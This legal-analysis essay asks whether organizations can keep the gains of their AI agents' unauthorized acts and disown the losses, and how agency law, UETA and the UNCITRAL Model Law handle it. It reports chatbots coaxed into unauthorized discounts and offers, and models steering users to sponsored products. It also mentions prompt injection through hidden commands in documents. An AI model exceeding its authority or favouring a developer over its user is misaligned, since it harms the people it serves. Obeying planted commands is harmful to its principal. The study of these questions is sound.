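# Asymmetric ratification: how organizations keep the gains of AI actions and disown the harms

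## What it means to keep an AI system's gains and disown its harms

Asymmetric ratification is the practice of accepting an AI system's actions as one's own when they bring gains and disowning them when they cause harm. The phrase has no settled meaning in law, but it borrows from agency law, the rules on when one person's acts bind another. In that law, ratification means accepting, after the fact, an act that someone did in one's name without authority. Organizations now let software buy goods, answer customers and screen job applicants, and some face a similar choice once they see the results.

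A hypothetical company that makes office chairs shows the pattern without any software. Its purchasing agent may spend up to $50,000 on an order. In March, the agent orders $70,000 of steel tube. By delivery, the tube is worth $90,000, and the company, knowing that its agent overspent, takes the steel and pays the invoice. In June, the agent overspends again, ordering $70,000 of foam from a different supplier. This time the price falls, so the company writes to the supplier that the agent had no authority to place an order that large, refuses the delivery, and buys the same foam elsewhere for $50,000.

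In agency law, the chair company is the principal, the person or organization on whose behalf an agent acts. Each supplier is a third party, an outsider who deals with the agent or, in other cases, is harmed by it. The $50,000 cap limits the agent's actual authority, the power the principal has given it, expressly or by implication. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), drawn from an influential summary of US common law, an agent has actual authority to do something if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has conveyed, that the principal wants it done.

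Apparent authority is the power that a third party reasonably infers an agent has from what the principal has said or done. If the chair company had paid several earlier $70,000 invoices from the foam supplier without complaint, the supplier could reasonably have assumed that the agent was authorized to make another purchase of that size. The company would then owe the money, even if it had privately set the agent a lower limit.

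When an agent lacks apparent authority, the company can choose whether to be bound by what it did. The company ratified the steel order, which gives the order the same effect as if the agent had held authority all along. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third of Agency* (2018) quotes a definition of ratification as "the affirmance of a prior act done by another". The company repudiated the foam order, refusing to be bound by an act done in its name. Neither step needs a formal declaration. Under the Louisiana Civil Code's *Ratification* (1984), a person who knows of the obligation and accepts its benefit has ratified it tacitly.

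In 1846 the Supreme Judicial Court of Maine considered nearly the same facts. It imagined a merchant whose broker shows the seller a written price limit and then exceeds it. If the merchant learns of this on receiving the goods and keeps or sells them anyway, he owes the higher price. But if he learns too late to undo the purchase without loss, he owes neither the goods nor the extra money. The court put that loss on the seller because the seller had seen the limit.

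Most legal systems forbid a principal to accept the good part of a transaction and reject the bad part, but the steel and foam orders are separate transactions. The UNC School of Government's *Agency—Ratification* (2019), a model jury instruction for North Carolina, notes that ratifying one act does not require ratifying an entirely different one. The company therefore has room to choose which order to ratify based on how each turned out. DeMott, in *Ratification*, likens the principal's position to holding an option, a right to take up a deal later, knowing what the market did in the meantime. The supplier may have turned other buyers away because it believed the order was firm. But DeMott also observes that in the United States third parties invoke ratification far more often than principals do, so in practice it serves mostly to hold principals to transactions.

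Suppose now that the purchasing agent is a program. Engineers use "AI agent" for software that can carry out a multi-step task, such as finding a supplier and placing the order, with little supervision. The legal meaning of "agent" is narrower. The American Law Institute defines agency as a relationship between two persons in which the agent consents to act under the principal's control, which excludes a program because it is not a person and cannot consent. Economists use the term more loosely, and describe a "principal-agent problem" when someone relies on another party who may know more or want something different. Kolt (2026) applies both the economic theory and the legal doctrine to AI agents, and finds that they raise the familiar problems of hidden information, discretion and loyalty.

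The substitution hurts the foam supplier because a human agent who exceeds authority can be held personally liable. With software, as the law firm Venable's *Rogue AI Agents Won’t Be Testifying—You Will* points out, there is no separate legal actor to absorb or share the loss, and US courts have not squarely decided how agency doctrine applies. One way around this is attribution, a legal rule that treats an automated system's action as the action of a particular person. Under such a rule, the order counts as the company's own, and nobody has to decide whether the program is an "agent".

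### Who can disown an output, and how

Several parties may be involved when an AI system harms someone. The developer builds or supplies the AI model or agent. The deployer is the organization that puts the system to work in its business. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Microsoft deploying Bing, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 model. The user is whoever gives the system instructions. The chair company is both deployer and user, but a customer typing into a shop's chatbot is only a user.

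The developer, the deployer and the user can each shift responsibility for an unwelcome output to someone else. A developer can tell the deployer that it supplied a general tool and that the deployer chose the job. The deployer can tell the user that the answer came with a warning to check it, or can blame the developer for a faulty model. A user whose shopping assistant buys the wrong thing can tell the shop that the assistant misread the instructions. Sometimes that user has a real grievance, because a deployer can make the agent favour the deployer's interests over the user's. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) singles out this problem.

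A longer chain may also soften judgments of the people in it. In an experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged a human user less harshly when the scenario also included a developer, especially when the AI had more autonomy, while their ratings of the AI hardly changed. Nguyen and colleagues stress that the AI cannot be a defendant or compensate a victim, so if everyone in the chain successfully denies responsibility, the injured party bears the loss.

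The denials themselves come in four kinds, which differ in when the organization makes them and in whether they have any legal force.

An organization can try to escape legal liability for an AI system's actions by denying that the system had authority to take them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes the two usual arguments: that no agency relationship ever existed, or that the agent exceeded its limits. In *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, Hinojosa recounts a social media post about a small UK business whose chatbot gave a customer a code for 80% off after an hour of coaxing. The owner refunded the deposit, cancelled the order, which was worth thousands of pounds, and explained that the code was invalid. The bot had no actual authority to give discounts, but Hinojosa argues that apparent authority should generally bind businesses to what their chatbots promise, since a customer cannot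 tell an authorized promise from an unauthorized one. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal reached a similar result on the basis of negligent misrepresentation instead.

Much of the disowning happens in contracts, before anything has gone wrong. A disclaimer is a term or notice that denies responsibility for an output in advance. An indemnity is a promise, which either party can make, to cover the other's losses from a stated cause. A vendor of AI agents can disclaim liability, cap damages and make human review a condition of the agreement, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, while a business customer can ask the vendor to indemnify it for anything the agent does without permission. These terms divide losses between the companies that sign them but do not bind consumers or regulators.

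A company can blame its model in public without making a legal argument. KSL's *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise* describes how a warranty company agreed in an online chat to pay a homeowner, Robert Brown, $3,000 for a broken air conditioner. Brown says that when the money didn't arrive, a representative told him the company had been running a new AI for about a week and that it was "miscommunicating to people". The company refused to pay, then paid after KSL contacted it. Katie Hass, who directs Utah's Division of Consumer Protection, told KSL that companies used to blame rogue salespeople in the same way, and that the chatbot excuse would not work in Utah either.

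In the remaining kind, the organization does the opposite and denies that the tool made the decision at all. A blogger, That Privacy Guy, alleges that the delivery company Bolt passed off an automated refusal to refund a missing éclair as the work of a human reviewer. This is one person's account of one complaint, so it is weak evidence of how common the practice is. A firm that sells software for ranking job applicants could similarly say that its product only produced scores and that the employer made the choice.

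### What counts as asymmetry

Disowning an AI system's output counts as asymmetric ratification only if the same organization accepts the gain and refuses the loss from comparable actions. Actions are comparable when the same system, or a similar one, does the same sort of job with about the same authority or lack of it. In the chair company's case, the agent broke the same limit by the same amount both times. Only the market price differed, so the price is the obvious explanation for the company's change of position. If the foam had arrived rotten, its condition would be another possible explanation.

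A dispute at a Toronto car dealership shows how little a single refusal settles. The Drive (2026) reported that a customer looking to sell back a 2021 BMW received a text from "Quinn" offering C$27,162.79. The customer asked for C$28,000, which Quinn reportedly said "sounds reasonable". A salesperson then called to say that Quinn was a chatbot and had made the offer in error. UCDA, a dealers' association, says the dealership then offered C$20,000. It eventually honored the original figure.

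The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot* argues that a business should not hand a job to a machine and then refuse to stand behind what the machine says. The complaint about fairness has force, but the gain it refers to is the saving on staff, not a comparable deal that favored the dealership. Stronger evidence of asymmetry would be a case in which Quinn offered a seller far too little, the seller agreed, and the dealership held the seller to the deal. The refusal may also have an ordinary legal explanation. In UCDA's opinion, no enforceable contract existed, because the customer had made a counteroffer and a party can generally revoke an offer. If that is right, the dealership could have withdrawn the same offer had a human made it.

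A policy can also be harsh without being asymmetric. Suppose a dealership says that no chatbot offer binds either side until a manager signs it. Customers may dislike this policy, but it is symmetric if the dealership applies it both to offers that would make it money and to offers that would lose it money.

The full pattern is hard to prove because public disputes show companies disowning harms much more often than they show companies keeping gains. Refusing to honor something an AI system did produces complaints, lawsuits and news stories. But when a company quietly keeps a good deal that its software had no authority to make, the other side may never learn that there was anything to question. Even a long list of refusals would therefore not establish the asymmetry.

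### Why the loss matters for alignment

Alignment here means getting an AI system to do what the people responsible for it intend, within limits that protect others. It depends partly on monitoring, which means spending on testing, limits, logs and human review to make harmful actions less likely or easier to trace. How much a deployer spends should depend on its retained share of loss, the fraction of the harm to others that it ends up paying for.

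Suppose the chair company's software makes errors that cost suppliers $10,000 in an average year, and a human check on large orders would prevent all of them for $3,000. A company that pays for the whole loss will buy the check. If it can disown four-fifths of the loss, the check saves it only $2,000, so the company does better without it. The errors continue, although preventing them would have cost less than the damage.

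A company that keeps the gains and disowns the losses can profit when its software exceeds its spending limit. Suppose half of the oversized orders gain $20,000 each and half lose $20,000. If the company accepts both results, it makes nothing on average. If it ratifies the winners and repudiates the losers, it makes an average of $10,000 an order, and would make more if the software took bigger risks. It would also have a reason to keep the spending limit in a written policy and out of the code, because a limit in the code would stop the oversized orders, while a written one lets them go through and gives the company grounds to repudiate them later.

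The arithmetic assumes that an organization bears none of a loss it disowns, but it often ends up bearing some. Suppliers who have lost money once may demand written confirmation or charge more. The warranty company and the BMW dealership both eventually paid without a court order, and UCDA remarks that the dealer got bad publicity even though, in its view, the law was on the dealer's side. A large customer-facing brand probably bears more of its losses than its contracts suggest, while a little-known company whose suppliers have nowhere else to sell may bear less.

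This doesn't mean the deployer should always pay. Hinojosa considers the objection that liability for every stray promise would make firms slow to adopt chatbots or lead them to overspend on compliance, and answers that it would push them to improve accuracy and set clearer limits. That answer is persuasive for a customer who asks an ordinary question and gets a wrong reply, but weaker for the shopper who spent an hour talking a chatbot into an 80% discount. Making the shop honor that discount code would give it a reason to test its chatbot, but would also encourage other shoppers to try the same thing.

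## What agency law says about accepting some unauthorized acts and refusing others

US agency law lets a principal accept one unauthorized deal and refuse another, as long as it accepts or refuses each deal as a whole. The main rules are in chapter 4 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which is not binding law, but courts and legislatures widely treat it as authoritative. DeMott, who oversaw its drafting, finds two principles in the law of ratification that sometimes conflict: an unauthorized deal should bind a principal only if the principal consents, and the principal should not be able to use that freedom to treat third parties unfairly.

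### The rules in order, from consent to estoppel

Under section 4.01, a principal can ratify in words or through conduct from which others can reasonably infer consent. Silence alone is normally not enough, even from a principal that knows all the facts. It may be enough if the principal has dealt with the third party through the same agent before and has reason to know that the third party will take silence as consent.

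Keeping the benefit of a deal is common evidence of consent. Under section 2310 of California's Civil Code, a principal can ratify an act by accepting or keeping its benefit with notice of the act. The Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction, *CACI No. 3710. Ratification* (2025), lets jurors infer approval when a defendant voluntarily keeps the benefits after learning what the agent did.

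That inference can fail, as DeMott shows with *Siener v. Zeff*, a 2008 Colorado case. A lawyer settled a client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission and stole the money. The client then recovered $25,000 from a state bar fund for victims of dishonest lawyers. The other driver's insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by keeping this payment. The court would not accept that without more facts, because the client had signed nothing under which taking the fund's money would count as approving the lawyer's deal.

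Under section 4.02, ratification gives the agent authority retroactively. This normally clears the agent of blame too, but a principal that ratifies only to avoid a loss keeps its claims against the agent. If an agent lends out the principal's money without authority and the borrower goes bankrupt, the principal can ratify the loan to try to recover the money in the bankruptcy and still pursue the agent for the rest. Under sections 4.03 and 4.04, a principal can ratify an act only if the actor acted, or claimed to act, as an agent, and if the principal existed at the time of the act and has legal capacity when it ratifies.

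Under section 4.05, a ratification comes too late once it would have "adverse and inequitable effects on the rights of third parties". This includes ratification after the third party has announced that it is withdrawing. If the foam supplier learns that the chair company's agent overspent and cancels at once, the company cannot revive the order by ratifying it the next day. The wording also seems broad enough to bar ratification by a company that waits until the price has moved a long way, though a court would have to decide how long a wait and how large a price change is unfair.

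The knowledge requirement in section 4.06 protects a principal that approves a deal without knowing the material facts or realizing that it doesn't know them. Some courts state it very strictly. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification* (2025), a model instruction for federal juries, calls for "a conscious and affirmative decision" by a principal with complete knowledge of all relevant events.

A company that chooses not to learn the terms of an unauthorized contract can still be bound by it, as the Arkansas Supreme Court's *Froug, Smulian & Co. v. Outcault Advertising Company* (1914) shows. Gavin, who wrote advertisements for Froug, Smulian & Co., signed a contract without authority for a supply of advertising cuts, the printing blocks for illustrations. He told a member of the firm that it need pay only for the cuts it used. The firm used some, paid for those, and offered to return the rest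 when the seller asked for the balance. It had to pay the whole balance because it knew that somebody had made a contract in its name, took the benefits and never asked to see the terms, and so bore the risk that Gavin was wrong. Even with this exception, the knowledge requirement can give a company a reason to keep its reviewers from looking too closely.

*Froug* also illustrates section 4.07, the ban on partial ratification. The firm could not keep the cuts it liked and reject the rest of the contract. Under section 2311 of the California code, ratifying part of an indivisible transaction ratifies the whole, and a California appeals court held in 1965 that a principal cannot "split an agency transaction" to take the benefits without the burdens. The ban also covers the agent's methods. If an agent wins a contract by making unauthorized false statements, a principal that ratifies the contract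 also takes on the legal consequences of those statements.

Section 4.08 covers a principal that only appears to have ratified. Suppose the chair company emails the foam supplier to confirm a delivery date, and the supplier reasonably reads this as approval and turns away another buyer. The company may then be estopped (legally barred) from denying that it ratified the order, even if nobody there decided to approve it.

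These rules apply to wrongs as well as contracts. In California, an employer can become liable for an employee's assault by ratifying it. Failing to fire the employee may be evidence of ratification, according to a 2012 decision quoted by the Judicial Council of California. If the doctrine applied to software, leaving a chatbot running after learning that it had been deceiving customers could similarly be evidence that a company had ratified the deception.

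### An option that the third party gives away

DeMott's comparison of ratification to an option explains why the rules on timing and partial ratification matter. The right to ratify has value even if the principal never uses it. The chair company could treat its agent's $70,000 foam order as a fallback and spend two weeks asking other suppliers for quotes, then repudiate the order if one offers the same foam for $65,000 and ratify it otherwise. Meanwhile, the first supplier holds the foam for free because it believes it has a sale.

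The option to ratify is more valuable when the principal can keep its decision secret. In the United States, England and France, a ratification can take effect even if the principal tells neither the agent nor the third party. A company could therefore record its approval internally and decide later whether to disclose it. The supplier would have trouble proving the approval existed. German and South African law require the principal to tell the agent or the third party, and Dutch law requires it to tell the third party.

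Partial ratification would make the imbalance worse. Suppose the agent exceeds its limit with a single order for foam, priced $10,000 below market, and glue, priced $15,000 above. The whole order loses $5,000, so the company will refuse it. If the company could accept only the foam, it would gain $10,000 and leave the seller with a discount it may have offered only to sell the glue.

Dutch law sometimes requires a third party to accept a partial ratification, when accepting it fits the general duty to limit one's own losses. The third party can claim the rest from the agent, but that claim is worth little if the agent has no money or has disappeared.

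Some third parties know that the agent lacks authority and gamble that the principal will approve the deal anyway. DeMott still thinks the principal usually has the advantage, because it decides whether to ratify and when to announce its decision.

Some legal systems limit the principal's advantage. In Germany, the third party can demand that the principal state whether it ratifies. If the principal does not answer within two weeks, the law treats the silence as a refusal, and any later ratification has no effect. This stops the principal from waiting indefinitely, but the principal can still escape a deal that has gone bad by saying nothing. Dutch law has a similar procedure but allows a reasonable period instead of two weeks. An early version of the Principles of European Contract Law, a set of model rules, treated silence after a demand as acceptance, but a later version went back to treating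 it as refusal. Belgium sets no deadline for ratification, but a long silence there can count as approval.

Legal systems differ most on whether the third party can withdraw before the principal ratifies. The US rule allows it, apparently even if the third party knew from the start that the agent lacked authority. German law allows it only if the third party did not know. English law does not allow it, because ratification takes effect from the time of the original deal and overrides the withdrawal. Under Dutch law, a withdrawal made to get a better price elsewhere has no effect.

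A right to withdraw gives the third party an option of its own, but DeMott considers it probably weaker than the principal's option to ratify. The principal can extinguish the right by ratifying first. The right is also hard to use in time, which matters a great deal when software does the buying. A supplier that believes it has a firm order has no reason to withdraw, and by the time it learns about the spending limit, the company may already have decided whether to ratify.

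### Ten deals beyond the limit

None of these rules stops a principal from choosing among separate deals. Suppose the chair company's agent, whose limit is still $50,000, places ten $70,000 orders, each with a different supplier. When the company finds out, nine of the loads are worth $80,000 each and the tenth is worth $40,000. It ratifies the nine, gaining $90,000, and repudiates the tenth, avoiding a $30,000 loss. If it had to accept all ten or none, it would accept them all and gain only $60,000.

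If the agent had no apparent authority, the company may lawfully ratify nine of the orders and refuse the tenth. Section 4.07 prevents it from taking the steel in one order while refusing to pay the freight on it, but each order is a complete contract with a different supplier. The tenth supplier gets nothing, and it cannot object that the company gave the other nine everything they bargained for.

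The result may change if the orders arrive one at a time. Suppose the agent places one a month, and each time the company notices the overspending and pays. By the tenth month, the agent could reasonably believe that the company no longer cares about the limit. Under a comment to section 2.02 of the Restatement, which DeMott quotes, it matters whether the principal knew about similar earlier actions and did not object. If the agent's belief is reasonable, the agent has actual authority and the tenth order binds the company, even if the supplier has never dealt with the company before.

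Apparent authority would help the tenth supplier only if it had itself seen the company tolerate some of the earlier orders, because the American Law Institute's definition requires a belief "traceable to the principal's manifestations". A supplier that didn't know about the other nine orders would have to prove actual authority from the company's internal emails and payment records, which it probably won't see unless it sues.

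A company could accept all nine orders and try to protect its right to refuse the tenth by telling the agent and the supplier, after each order, that it was approving only that order and that the limit still applied. The first notice would be convincing, but after nine notices and nine payments, a court might reasonably conclude that the limit was no longer real.

Speed matters because acquiescence counts only if it comes before the disputed deal. A human buyer might take most of a year to place ten oversized orders, which gives the company time to object or visibly fail to object. Software could place all ten over a weekend, before anyone returns to work. The company could then accept some of the orders and refuse others, with no history of tolerating overspending to be held against it.

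In *Agentic...Zombies?*, law professor David Hoffman describes a larger version of the problem that he and Bridget McCormack devised. A company's purchasing agent completes 12,000 transactions with hundreds of suppliers over a weekend. Because of a configuration error, it accepts a clause that makes the company indemnify the suppliers. On Monday the staff accept the goods and pay the invoices as usual. Hoffman argues that under ordinary doctrine, a company that knowingly takes these benefits has ratified the contracts, including terms it never saw. He argues that pleading ignorance "runs straight into willful blindness".

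That is persuasive if the company had ignored a warning, but less so if nobody had reason to suspect the clause. The firm in *Froug* knew that its employee had signed something without authority, whereas Hoffman's company may think everything went normally. It would have a good defense under the Ninth Circuit's wording. Once it discovers the clause, it would have to accept or reject each contract as a whole. But it could choose separately for each of the 12,000 contracts, and with decent records it could sort them by profit in minutes.

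### Whether software can be an agent at all

The ratification rules were written for human agents and for organizations that act through humans. A comment to section 1.04 of the Restatement excludes programs: "At present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them." *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes this as the apparent consensus but points out that "at present" leaves room for change. The comment cites only one article in support and omits earlier scholarship that disagreed.

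Some of the scholars Kolt surveys would apply agency law to software. John Fischer argued in 1997 that if a principal uses a computer as it would use a human agent, the law should treat the two alike. Matthew Scherer notes that agency law already expects agents to use discretion and sometimes to defy instructions. Anthony Bellia objects that a relationship between a user and a bot with actual authority would be unrecognizable as agency. Samir Chopra and Laurence White suggest a compromise in which the case for applying agency law grows stronger as the software becomes more autonomous.

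Simon Chesterman objects that agency law stops helping where software acts most independently, because a principal is not liable for acts beyond its agent's actual or apparent authority. Applied literally, the doctrine would make it easier for a company to disown its software as the software became harder to control. Kolt quotes a similar warning from Matthew Oliver that operators could avoid liability for harms to third parties "by failing to control the AI programs they operate".

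Kolt uses agency law to identify problems and possible rules, but does not propose applying it directly. One rule Kolt finds useful makes a principal liable for its own negligence in selecting, training or supervising an agent. A comparable rule for AI would answer much of Oliver's worry, because failing to control the program would itself be the fault. It would do less for a supplier whose order the organization repudiated, because the supplier's complaint is about a broken contract rather than an injury.

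Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, more firmly reject applying agency law directly to AI agents, because software cannot consent and does not fear penalties. Their earlier paper, *AI Agents and the Law*, gives the example of a human agent who spends $150 against a $100 limit and owes the extra $50. The threat of owing that money has no effect on a program.

Desai and Riedl also describe what would happen if the law favored principals in every respect. Principals would keep the profitable deals their agents made and disavow the others. Third parties could then never rely on an agent, so principals would lose the main benefit of having agents, which is doing more business than they could alone. This is a strong reason for lawmakers to protect third parties, but a weaker reason to expect companies to restrain themselves, since the company that repudiates an order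 keeps the saving while the damage to trust falls on every company that uses agents.

Their own solution relies mainly on engineering. Online purchases go through application programming interfaces, which programs use to exchange requests, and succeed only if the seller's system cooperates. Sellers could require a buyer's software to identify its principal and prove its spending limit before they accept an order. The foam supplier's system would then have rejected the $70,000 order, leaving nothing to ratify or repudiate. This would work well where both sides build it, but a company that profits when suppliers can't see its software's spending limit has little reason to take part.

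### Who the principal is

Agency law also assumes that somebody can identify the principal. In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue that this is often impossible with AI, because the company that trains the model, the company that hosts it, the application developer and the user all shape what it does. They add that an AI system cannot reliably fulfill an agent's duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience, and that liability cannot deter it.

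The third party may also be shaping the agent's behavior. A supplier can hide commands in a document that an AI agent reads, a technique called prompt injection. This comes close to changing the agent's instructions, which a salesperson cannot do to a human buyer, even with flattery. Agency law protects third parties because they rely in good faith on what the principal has done, so a supplier that planted the instruction to order 1,000 chairs cannot claim that protection.

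Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, calls the developer of an AI agent a "shadow principal" because the agent supposedly acts for its user, but the developer has a persistent and largely hidden influence over what it does. Lee argues that current agency law doesn't deal adequately with such a developer, and would adapt the doctrine to do so rather than abandon it. A few months earlier, Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, had used the same phrase for developers, platform providers and advertisers.

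Most of the 23 language models in a study cited by Cheong and colleagues recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. Suppose a user asks an AI shopping assistant for a printer under $200 and it buys a sponsored one for $260. If the user keeps the printer, they have probably ratified the purchase under ordinary doctrine. But they may not know that the developer earned a commission on the sale, which is arguably a material fact. If the user repudiates the purchase, the dispute is between the user and the shop, even though the developer's design caused it.

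Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) suggests one way to involve the developer, which is to treat the company that provides an AI purchasing agent as the legal agent and its customer as the principal. An injured party would then have a legal person to sue, often one with money. The customer would also keep the option to accept or refuse a purchase that the software made without authority, because a court could still ask whether the customer had ratified it.

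The provider could try to use ratification against the customer. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a conference submission that makes many of the same arguments as Cheong and colleagues, warns that providers can require users to approve an AI agent's actions after the fact, and so present a harmful outcome as the user's own decision. The knowledge requirement should offer some protection, because clicking "approve" beneath a summary of forty completed actions is poor evidence that the user knew the material facts about any of them.

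### Why a mere tool leaves nothing to ratify

The Restatement's own position avoids most of these difficulties. In a 2006 article that Kolt quotes, DeMott compared software agents to "a typewriter, a calculator, or a fax machine". A fax machine has no authority to exceed. If the chair company's purchasing program is also a tool, an order it sends is the company's own order, and the $50,000 limit is an internal setting that the program failed to follow.

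On this view only the company has acted, so it has no one else's act to ratify and cannot choose later whether to accept the program's orders. Each of the ten orders binds it as soon as the contract forms, and it takes the $30,000 loss along with the $90,000 gain. A rule of attribution in the UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting, a United Nations template for national legislation, has a similar result.

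The company would still have the ordinary defenses to a contract, most obviously mistake. It would presumably plead mistake only about orders that lost money, so some asymmetry would remain. But in US law, a party that was alone in its mistake can usually escape the contract only if the other side caused the error or had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. The defense would therefore probably fail against a supplier that accepted an ordinary order at the market price.

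The tool view can be harsh on individuals. Desai and Riedl mention law professor Jonathan Zittrain's hypothetical of a customer who orders from Domino's through an AI agent and ends up with a thousand pizzas. If the software were a legal agent, the customer could say it had no authority to buy so many. If it is a tool, the customer has to argue that the restaurant should have realized something was wrong. That argument would probably succeed for a thousand pizzas, but it might well fail for twelve.

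Under another view, some exchanges between machines create no contract, so the customer would not be bound. James Toomey, whose article Hoffman reviews, argues that two language models trading offers do not form an agreement, because neither means anything by its words. Hoffman accepts this for programs unconnected to any human purpose, but not for software that a company has deployed to do business. He expects that if companies could escape liability by saying "my agent did it, not me," they would deploy AI more aggressively and disclaim more of what it did.

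The tool view also does not cover Lee's shadow principals. The Restatement calls programs the instruments of "the persons who use them", which suggests the customer or the deployer, so a developer that steered the purchase would not be a party to the contract.

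## Statutes and model laws that assign automated actions to their user

American commercial law adopted the view of software as a tool in 1999, seven years before the Restatement did. That year, a national body of state law commissioners completed the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a template that nearly every state has since enacted. In UETA, an "electronic agent" is a program that can start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing it. Under the drafters' official comment, such a program is a tool despite its name, and whoever uses it is generally responsible for the results.

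### UETA and E-SIGN

Section 9 of UETA attributes an electronic record, such as an order, to a person if it was that person's act, and the comment extends this to the acts of the person's software. In one of the drafters' examples, which is close to the chair company's case, a computer programmed to buy goods when it receives certain inventory data sends a purchase order in its owner's name. The order is attributed to the owner, as it would be if an employee had typed it with permission.

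The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, which follows the uniform text, allows two electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions. A company therefore cannot avoid a contract merely by arguing that nobody there meant to buy anything. The drafters reasoned that the necessary intention comes from programming the machine and putting it to use.

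The computer in the drafters' example stays within its programming, however, and they assumed that the software of their time could do nothing else. They foresaw programs that would learn and act autonomously, and left courts to adapt the definition if such programs arrived. A company whose purchasing agent had exceeded its $50,000 limit could argue that the old rule no longer fits, but the argument seems weak. The drafters attributed a tool's results to its user because a tool has no will of its own, and exceeding a spending limit doesn't give a program one.

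The federal statute gives such a company a slightly stronger argument. Under the U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*, usually called E-SIGN, nobody can deny a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, "so long as the action of any such electronic agent is legally attributable" to the person to be bound. Congress did not define when an action is attributable, so the answer has to come from other law, which in most states is section 9.

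Section 10 of UETA also covers errors, and mostly protects people who make mistakes when dealing with automated systems. Suppose a café owner wants 10 chairs, types 100 on the chair company's website, and gets no chance to correct the number. The owner can escape the order by promptly reporting the mistake, following reasonable instructions for returning the chairs, and not using or benefiting from them. The company cannot remove this right by contract, but it can prevent such claims by adding a confirmation page. The drafters say they wanted to give businesses a reason to build such safeguards.

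If the company's own software makes the error, the company gets no equivalent right. The company can rely only on the ordinary defense of mistake, unless the two sides had agreed on a security procedure that would have caught the error.

The drafters also saw that people could use a right to cancel to speculate on prices. Under the comment, if the goods change in value before the café owner can first return them, adequate restitution is impossible and the owner cannot cancel. Ratification law is looser, since a principal can watch the market for a while before deciding whether to ratify.

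### The Model Law, from recognition to attribution

The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting updates this approach for AI. The United Nations trade law commission adopted it in July 2024 and later published it with an official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). In December 2024 the General Assembly recommended that all states consider it favorably, but it is not binding until a country enacts it. Its definition of an automated system expressly includes "non-deterministic" systems, whose output cannot be fully predicted from their input, so countries that enact it would avoid the gap that UETA's drafters left for courts to fill.

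Under article 5, a contract is not invalid solely because no human reviewed the steps that formed it. The same applies to individual actions under a contract, so an insurer cannot disown an automated claim approval, and a policyholder cannot challenge an automated rejection, solely because no human reviewed it. A contract can still require human sign-off, and an action taken without it may be invalid under that term.

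Article 7 attributes an automated action by whatever procedure the parties have agreed on. If they haven't agreed on one, the action belongs to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if that person knew nothing of the particular steps it took. UNCITRAL's guide lists factors that may help to identify this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, and who benefited from the action. Because benefit is a factor, a company that takes the profit from its software's orders gives evidence that the orders are its own.

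Article 7(3) bars a company from denying attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected, which is the most natural excuse. Article 7(4) leaves the legal consequences of attribution, including who pays, to other rules, such as the law of mistake. The company may also have a claim against the software vendor whose agent placed the order, but the Model Law doesn't regulate that relationship. The company could therefore owe the foam supplier in full and recover nothing from the vendor.

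### One pricing error under articles 7 and 8

Countries can choose whether to adopt Article 8, which makes an exception to the principle that a business bears the risk of what its automated system does. The other party cannot rely on an action if the business could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the business didn't expect it.

Say the chair company now uses an AI agent to set its retail prices. The agent mistakes a competitor's seat cushion for a chair and cuts the price of a $400 chair to $40. A hotel orders 50 of them, paying $2,000 for chairs that normally cost $20,000.

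Under article 7, the $40 offer is the company's, even if its managers did not expect it. Under article 8, the company first has to show that it could not reasonably have expected the price. That would be difficult if the agent had confused cushions and chairs in a test the month before. If the company can show this, the outcome depends on what the hotel knew. If the hotel bought the same chair for $400 in the spring, it should probably have realized that something was wrong, so it could not insist on delivery and the company would avoid an $18,000 shortfall.

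The result changes if the agent's mistake produces a price of $340. A 15% discount looks like an ordinary sale, so the hotel has no reason to be suspicious, and the company has to deliver the chairs for $3,000 less than it wanted. The company would also be bound by the oversized foam order from the earlier example, because a $70,000 order at the market price looks normal to a supplier that cannot see the spending limit. Article 8 therefore protects companies from obvious errors but not from plausible ones, which are probably more common.

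The hotel could also use the exception in article 8 against the company if the agent listed the chair at $4,000 and the hotel's purchasing software accepted.

The principal keeps some of its option. Article 8 stops the hotel from relying on the $40 price, but its wording doesn't stop the company from holding the hotel to the deal if the company would rather clear its warehouse. The article also sets no deadline for deciding. The hotel would be unlikely to object to receiving $40 chairs, but it might have turned down another seller while it waited.

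The second condition is harder to apply when the buyer is also a program. If the hotel's software ordered the chairs within a second of the price change, nobody at the hotel knew about the change. UNCITRAL's drafters considered a rule that would have determined a party's state of mind from how its system was designed and put into operation. Singapore's courts had faced the same question in *Quoine v. B2C2*, a dispute over automated cryptocurrency trades. The drafters dropped the rule and left the matter to judges. A judge should still be able to apply the words "could reasonably be expected to have known" by asking what a sensible hotel buyer would have thought of a $40 chair.

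Under Article 10, a party likewise cannot escape the consequences of breaking a legal rule solely because it used an automated system, unless another law provides otherwise. The guide extends this to failing to perform a contract, so the chair company could not excuse cancelling confirmed orders by explaining that its software had done it. The drafters also considered requiring operators to ensure that their systems obey the law, but dropped the idea as their focus shifted from operators, who may not be parties to the contract, to the contracting parties.

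### The European Law Institute's exits for consumers and businesses

The European Law Institute (ELI), an association that drafts proposals for legislators, began with a strict rule in its *Guiding Principles for Automated Decision in the EU* (2022): an automated decision is attributed to the operator, the organization that chose to use the system.

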